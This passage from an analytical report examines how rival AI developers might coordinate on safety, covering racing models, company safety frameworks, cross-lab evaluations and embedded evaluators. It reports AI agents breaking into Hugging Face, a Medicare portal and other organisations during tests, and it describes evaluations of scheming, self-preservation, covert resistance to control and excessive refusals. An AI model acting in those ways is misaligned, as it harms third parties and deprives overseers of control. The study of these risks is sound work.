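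That comparison shows what the firms would choose if they could decide jointly, but not what they will do when each decides for itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can be an equilibrium as soon as it is jointly better, but that racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 0.15 a year in this example. This is because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α. When both slow down, each loses less because its rival also stops eroding its profits.

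| Hazard a year | Better for both firms | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing or racing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing |

These cutoffs apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, they apply to the constant hazard that would make racing just as valuable.

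In the middle range, the firms face a coordination problem. At a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10 to each firm and racing 6.7, yet a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. One solution is for each firm to pace as long as the other does, under the threat that both will race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works in the middle range if and only if each firm individually gains more from pacing than from a race.

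Pacing also has to begin before the technology gets too far ahead of safety. With the same numbers, two evenly matched firms that are more than about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the threshold would rather race than wait, because waiting would mean pausing for more than three years and being in danger the whole time. Pacing has a further drawback for a leader, which has to let its rival catch up in the pacing equilibrium.

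Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. More patient firms may also pace at hazard levels where impatient ones would race.

### When firms can hide what they have built

Developers usually have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a model becomes visible, and starts to generate profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival can no longer close the gap when it starts racing too.

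If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms never pace, whatever the lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace at any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. For the running example, the formula gives a maximum lag of about six months at a hazard of 0.055, a year at 0.06 and nearly six years at 0.10. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because a small hidden lead is then enough to make cheating worthwhile.

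Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with employee-like access, from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. In their model, more openness of this kind never hurts, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability usually increases the danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing race, in which firms can respond to what they see. A developer that discovers its rival has abandoned restraint can speed up too, and that prospect discourages the rival from doing so. In the Armstrong model, developers cannot respond to each other, so information about a close competitor only encourages both to take more risk.

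### How far the assumptions carry

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and they point out that firms that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier. Under this assumption, cooperation between firms might do little for the public, because an agreement can only bring the firms to the level of risk that suits them. At a hazard of 0.04, the firms in the running example would race even if they trusted each other completely, because racing is more profitable for both. The chance of disaster within ten years would then be about 33 per cent.

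Both of their models also depend on what happens after firms stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when they stop. If the technology already built left a permanent risk, firms would have to live with the current level of risk anyway, so only its growth would give them a reason to stop. A severe but steady danger would not restrain them at all. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose". If firms could restart, the threshold would no longer set a limit, because threats to resume could keep a race going beyond it or persuade both sides to stop earlier.

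The main results cover two firms with identical prospects. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit at the threshold extends to any number of firms, provided that everyone sees every stop and knows that the others are rational. But the leading firm alone determines the danger, so one firm that never stops is enough to sustain it. If a developer is 80 per cent confident that each rival will stop, and the rivals' types are independent, it can be only 41 per cent confident that four rivals will all stop, and 13 per cent confident that nine will. These figures can't be applied directly to the two-firm table, because payoffs change with the number of firms, but each new competitor makes it harder to justify stopping first.

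Disagreement about the danger may be a bigger obstacle, because all these calculations assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose one firm in the running example estimates the hazard at 0.10 a year and the other at 0.04. The first would gain by pacing. The second values racing at 11.1 and pacing at 10, so it keeps racing and, as the more optimistic firm, sets the speed of development. To its worried rival it looks much like a crazy type, though it is acting sensibly on its own estimate. Embedded evaluators who reported only each firm's progress would not change the optimistic firm's mind.

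Evidence that both firms accepted might do so, but to agree on the evidence they would need some shared doctrine about how to measure danger. A government could also make the disagreement matter less by making progress less profitable, for example by taxing the extra profits from more advanced models. If α fell from 0.30 to 0.25, pacing would be the better choice for both firms at any hazard above 0.025, and the optimist would prefer it without revising its estimate.

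## Company safety frameworks as a shared doctrine

INPO's inspectors held every plant to a common standard, whereas each frontier developer has written its own. These safety frameworks state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They now share many terms, but they would be a shared doctrine only if they led two companies with the same test result to apply equivalent safeguards.

### What the companies agreed at Seoul

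In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

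Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, describes these as the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" (the company) to be intolerable.

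At the Seoul summit, the companies kept the power to choose their methods and to decide how much risk was too much. Under the theory of delegation, someone outside the company would set the limit on risk.

Governments planned to supply some of what was missing. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreement on any such thresholds.

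METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, when twenty companies had signed the commitments. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give them for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how good it was, so the counts mainly show that the companies organize their frameworks in similar ways.

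### Five companies on one risk

The table below compares five developers' rules on cyber capability, as METR found them in December 2025. This risk is useful to compare because all five developers address it, and because OpenAI has since had to apply its highest threshold to a real model. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the people responsible for fixing it don't yet know about.

| Developer | Capability that matters | What the developer would do |
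|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model during development, and guard against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
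| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Review a written safety case before general release |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network, exploits zero-days before defenders can fix them, or runs large-scale fraud | Stop development if the model uniquely enables such an outcome and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, with no fixed threshold | Test, consult experts and consider restricting access |
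| xAI | No fixed threshold, but comparison with a human professional | Rely on the model's basic refusals and reassess future models |

Suppose all five companies found that a new model could discover and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without help. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta would stop only if it could not mitigate the risk, and Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the model might add. Anthropic would investigate whether the model needed the company's stronger standard, while xAI has committed to little more than another assessment. Executives at any of these companies might be more cautious in practice than their framework requires, but a rival couldn't know that from the framework.

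The common vocabulary can hide these differences. OpenAI uses "Critical" for an unprecedented kind of threat, which calls for safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk without mitigation, which is closer to OpenAI's "High". Amazon uses "critical" for a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. A government official who heard that two companies had reached a critical cyber capability would have to look up both definitions to learn whether either should stop.

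Few frameworks give numerical thresholds, which would be easier to compare. One threshold set by Magic, a small developer of coding models, is a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. For biology and chemistry, xAI accepts a model that answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. It also accepts a model that is dishonest less than half the time on a test in which it is under pressure to lie. Outsiders can check limits like these, but a precise limit can still be lax, as xAI's limit on dishonesty is.

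### Who decides and who can check

All five companies keep the final decision inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process in the most detail. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision.

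OpenAI's leaders therefore both make the safety decision and answer for the company's commercial results. The board is a real check on them, but it is part of the same company. Outside testing happens only if OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and that such testing is "available and feasible". In the same revision, the company gave safety drills less priority in favour of continuous testing. Continuous testing may well find more faults, but it gives people less practice in responding to an emergency together.

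This arrangement faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were by then approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and described the safeguards that OpenAI required at that level.

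In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before the update, so OpenAI was settling its standard for Critical while preparing to release a model that had to meet it. A rival that had read the framework in July could not have predicted what OpenAI would require in September. There is still a good argument for waiting to set the standard, since nobody in 2025 could have known exactly which controls a model like Astra would need.

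OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but the company does not seem to have published a finished replacement for the 2025 framework by the end of that month.

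Outsiders also could not easily tell who was running the process. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders check its work. Its 2026 policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and METR has reviewed the part of the February report that deals with automated research. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These reviews are better evidence than a company's own account, but they covered selected questions about one company, and METR, like INPO, cannot order anyone to stop.

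### The clauses about competitors

Several frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals proceed without it. OpenAI writes that if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

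Google DeepMind's version is broader. In its February 2025 framework, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Before the 2026 revision, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less careful rival had already created the danger.

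Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and includes an appendix on competitors. The research institute GovAI describes the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security level intended to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. It did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to match a competitor's safeguard if that was more effective and cost about the same. The appendix remains in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

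Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause concerns how strong its safeguards must be once a rival has cut corners, while Anthropic's change affects whether it would pause at all and would apply if a rival were close behind, even one that had not cut corners.

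### How the least careful company sets the level

These clauses rest on a reasonable argument about misuse. Suppose two careful companies each block 90 per cent of attackers, a careless third blocks 20 per cent, and every attacker tries all the companies available. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attackers who get help from at least one company is as follows.

| Situation | Attackers who succeed |
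|---|---|
| Only the two careful companies operate | 19% |
| The careless company enters | 84% |
| One careful company relaxes to 25% | 96% |
| The other careful company does the same | 99% |

The careless company causes most of the harm. Once it has entered, the careful companies still bear the full cost of their safeguards but prevent much less harm. Those safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing, which a rival without it could use for customers or research.

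But the table also shows what happens when every company reasons this way. The first careful company to relax adds 12 percentage points to the attackers' success rate, which OpenAI's test might well rule out. The second adds only 3, because the first has already raised the rate. The test becomes easier to pass each time a company relaxes, and both careful companies end up barely more protective than the careless one. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival keeps it from dropping to the rival's level, but a company at 25 per cent would still meet that condition.

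Misjudgement could make this worse. If two companies underestimate each other's safeguards, they could take turns lowering their own while each believes it is still ahead. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would prevent this if companies could inspect each other's systems, but at present they mostly can't. OpenAI says it has made costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A company that took the requirement seriously would therefore rarely be able to use the clause.

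The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own model. If a model might escape its test environment and attack other people's computers, as happened to Hugging Face, a rival's carelessness does not make that model any safer to train, and each careless company adds its own accident risk. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers every category of risk the framework tracks, including models that improve themselves. A clause that applied only to misuse would fit the argument better.

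### Anthropic's reasons, and the objection to them

According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. If they didn't, Anthropic might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety, presumably because less careful companies would then lead the field. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

A promise to stop is most valuable when rivals have not stopped. If Anthropic keeps its promise only when it has a clear lead, the promise does not apply in a close race, when the formal models predict that companies will take the most risk. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. That may be true, but every developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop. Keeping the old promise even when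 doing so hurt Anthropic would also have given other companies the kind of evidence that builds mutual trust.

Anthropic has a good answer to part of this criticism. If it had concluded that it would not keep the promise, leaving it in the policy would have misled anyone who relied on it. In Afghanistan, hidden restrictions did more harm than those that allies had declared, because commanders could plan around the declared ones. Publishing the change made Anthropic's conduct easier to predict, but it also confirmed that rivals' behaviour would influence its own.

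### Grading the frameworks

Researchers have graded both the quality of the frameworks and whether companies keep their voluntary promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

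The low scores depend partly on how demanding the criteria are, and a young industry would probably do badly against standards from aviation or nuclear power. The gap between 35 and 52 matters more for the question of shared doctrine. If the companies already had similar practices, the best of them would gain little by copying the others. Their strengths evidently differ, which suggests that they could learn a good deal from each other without inventing anything new.

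*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept eight commitments. The companies had accepted these in 2023 or 2024, well before the White House accord of September 2026. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have had good security, but its rivals had no public evidence that it had kept its promise.

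Frameworks can also be hard to grade because they commit companies to so little. The April 2025 paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version better organized, but objected that its sections on safeguards barely mention how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and the examples in its appendix are only illustrations. Two companies could adopt the same requirement and still apply very different safeguards.

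### What the law has changed

Laws in California and the European Union have begun to make the frameworks compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size, but a developer that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law. The EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

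The effect is visible in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The two documents differ in important ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
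| Manipulation | Outside its scope | Within its scope, though OpenAI's approach is still exploratory |
| Top cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in almost the same words |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months, with the reasons for material changes published within 30 days |
| Outside experts | When OpenAI decides they are warranted | OpenAI "may" consult them |

The law has changed what OpenAI covers and how it defines a catastrophe. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion closely follow California's definition, which also applies to other large developers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but manipulation is back in a company document because the EU requires it. The law has had little effect on the cyber thresholds, however. Under the EU Code, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the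 model has not reached, but each company decides where the tiers lie. California's law likewise refers to the thresholds "used by" the developer.

This is management-based regulation of the kind Coglianese and Lazer described, and it has two weaknesses as a route to a shared doctrine. A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to keep it vague, because a specific promise is easier to break. And a company whose framework includes a competitor clause can lower its safeguards under that clause and still be following the framework.

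Coverage is uneven too. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to the models it offers in Europe. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes duties similar to California's, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether a second state law would make companies' approaches more alike. For now, the laws are leading companies to assess more of the same risks and publish similar documents, but have done much less to make them respond in the same way to the same danger.

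### The missing yardstick

OpenAI itself does not claim that the industry has a common doctrine. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that when the company published its own rules for disclosing misalignment in September 2026, it wrote that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for such disclosures. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company calls for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards.

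OpenAI's most specific proposal came around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing partly on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. It argues that common standards would let a careful company continue without losing ground to a careless one. Such standards would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses.

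OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI published come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

An outside body running the same test on every company's models would be a better start. The test would show whether two models were equally dangerous, and regulators could then see whether the companies responded alike. The companies would still have to agree on the response or accept one from a government. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

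## What rival labs test together, disclose and may lawfully agree

Armies build trust partly through exercises, in which units learn how their neighbours perform. Frontier AI developers came closest to this in June and early July 2025, when two leading rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. An outside body that tested every company's models would therefore have some experience to draw on.

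### Testing a rival's models

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other half. Both companies published on 27 August. Each tested the other's models through its API, the interface that outside programmers use, and relaxed some safety filters to let the tests run. All the models were already on the market. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text.

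| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the testers measured | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and the ability to undermine safety tests | Following the right instructions, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), false statements and scheming |
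| Better results | o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall | Claude was best at keeping to its system instructions when users' requests conflicted with them, and Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

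For the largest part of its work, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of long conversations. A second Claude model graded the results, normally without being told which model it was grading. Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", though all except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. Models were also sometimes too cautious. In the most extreme scenarios, o3 wrongly refused about 4 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1 per cent.

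Both companies warned against precise comparisons. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude may have scored well partly because the attacks were designed for a different target. Even so, Anthropic published the finding that a competitor's model matched or beat its own, and OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tried unusual scenarios outside OpenAI's priorities. This is some evidence of good faith, although neither company risked much. OpenAI, for example, had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out.

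The legal scholar Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared the competition authorities. They also had commercial reasons to do so. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, summarizing a Techzine article, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

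The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise by December 2026. A single round of tests falls well short of common training, which depends on repetition. The staff also did not rehearse a joint response to an emergency.

A third party can get deeper access without showing one company's secrets to another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text, which Anthropic's testers had lacked in 2025. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free access and computing credits. Outsiders can then compare companies, but the companies' own safety staff learn less about each other than they would by working together.

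### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that began in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a list that does not include xAI.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models' ability to act on their own. Sharing is voluntary. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF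 Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. But the Forum represents its members, and outsiders cannot independently judge how much each company contributes or whether any withholds its most embarrassing discoveries.

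One use of the Forum suggests that rivals share information easily when doing so also serves their own interests. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. Helping a rival stop such copying also protects a company's own market. Admitting a near miss, however, helps rivals but does some harm to the company's reputation, and none of the three categories is specifically about such accidents.

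In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting and calls for clearer legal protections for companies that share. OpenAI had an incident to report in July 2026.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

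On this account, OpenAI was slow to tell anyone because it was slow to find out, whereas Bülow knew that he had ordered a retreat. Mutual trust requires competence as well as honesty, because a company that does not know what its agents are doing cannot warn others, even if it wants to.

OpenAI then let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit. They published their findings on 26 August, just over five weeks after OpenAI's discovery. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having considerably worse judgement than human researchers. The investigation gave other companies far more to learn from than a press statement would have, but six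 days is not long for a case of this size.

The second incident involved Australia's Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face affair. This time OpenAI discovered the breach and notified the government only later. A company in this position has reasons to wait, because it needs to establish what its agents did and its lawyers will want to know what they are admitting. But the owner of a hacked system cannot repair it, or check whether anyone's records are affected, until it learns of the breach. The company that caused the harm should not decide how long that takes, because it benefits from delay while the victim bears the risk.

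Requiring a company to give a first, incomplete warning within a fixed time would deal with most of this. The company could still take weeks over the full explanation. The German armies of 1914 had no such duty, and the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary arrangements do not include one either.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company deserves credit for coming forward, but it did so two weeks after Hugging Face had made the subject hard to ignore, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of trust than one made without that pressure.

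Outsiders may learn more through the courts. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer that allegation at trial. But a lawsuit also gives other companies a reason to be careful about what they write down.

### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is inside the company before an accident, with access like an employee's, whereas investigators who arrive afterward depend on what the company has kept and chooses to show them. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay and committed Anthropic to having them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which calls for independent outside auditors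 but does not require companies to give them employee-like access.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would itself pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should serve as a developer's embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with it.

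METR followed in October, on stronger terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. METR can publish without permission, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

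OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. At least three of them published their own accounts, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi compares the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

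| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly resist control and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and records; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR setting priorities within that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed; a second study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
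| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examining the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These are useful studies by capable people, and no law required OpenAI to permit them, but the evaluators do not have the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI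 follows its own safety rules. That would probably be the most useful thing for a rival to know when deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more people. If they learn something informally, they can ask OpenAI to confirm it, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

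These rights will do little if employees are afraid to talk. At Peach Bottom, people working in the control room brought out the truth. At the start of October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing sensitive information to outsiders, including an external review group, without following the proper procedures. The three say they acted within their responsibilities, and OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, their colleagues will now think harder before telling an evaluator something awkward.

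### Secrets that rivals could use

Another limit is that an evaluator with generous access may still be unable to publish much of its evidence. METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details might help competing developers move faster.

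That worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company got faster would help its competitors do the same, and publishing it could make the race worse. But if the account is withheld, rivals and governments have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Developers can let the evaluators see such secrets because they come from non-profits, unlike many of INPO's inspectors, who come from other companies in the industry. But that independence also keeps what the evaluators learn from reaching the companies it might reassure.

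In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm needs to know whether its rival has stopped or sped up, but not how. Evaluators could therefore publish a few simple facts on a fixed schedule, such as whether a company has paused its largest training run, and keep the methods secret. Current agreements mostly cover the safety of particular models, so they would have to change to provide this transparency, and every developer near the frontier would have to take part. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have let in comparable teams of evaluators by December 2026.

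Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks. Those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds or leave.

### When a pause becomes a cartel

Even if the evaluators showed every company what the others were doing, the companies might still hesitate to agree on a pause, because American competition law could treat their agreement as a conspiracy.

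Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the parties' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint promise not to develop or release a product looks much like one.

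*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the law to coordinated pausing, a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what binds the developers to each other.

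| Arrangement | What links the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
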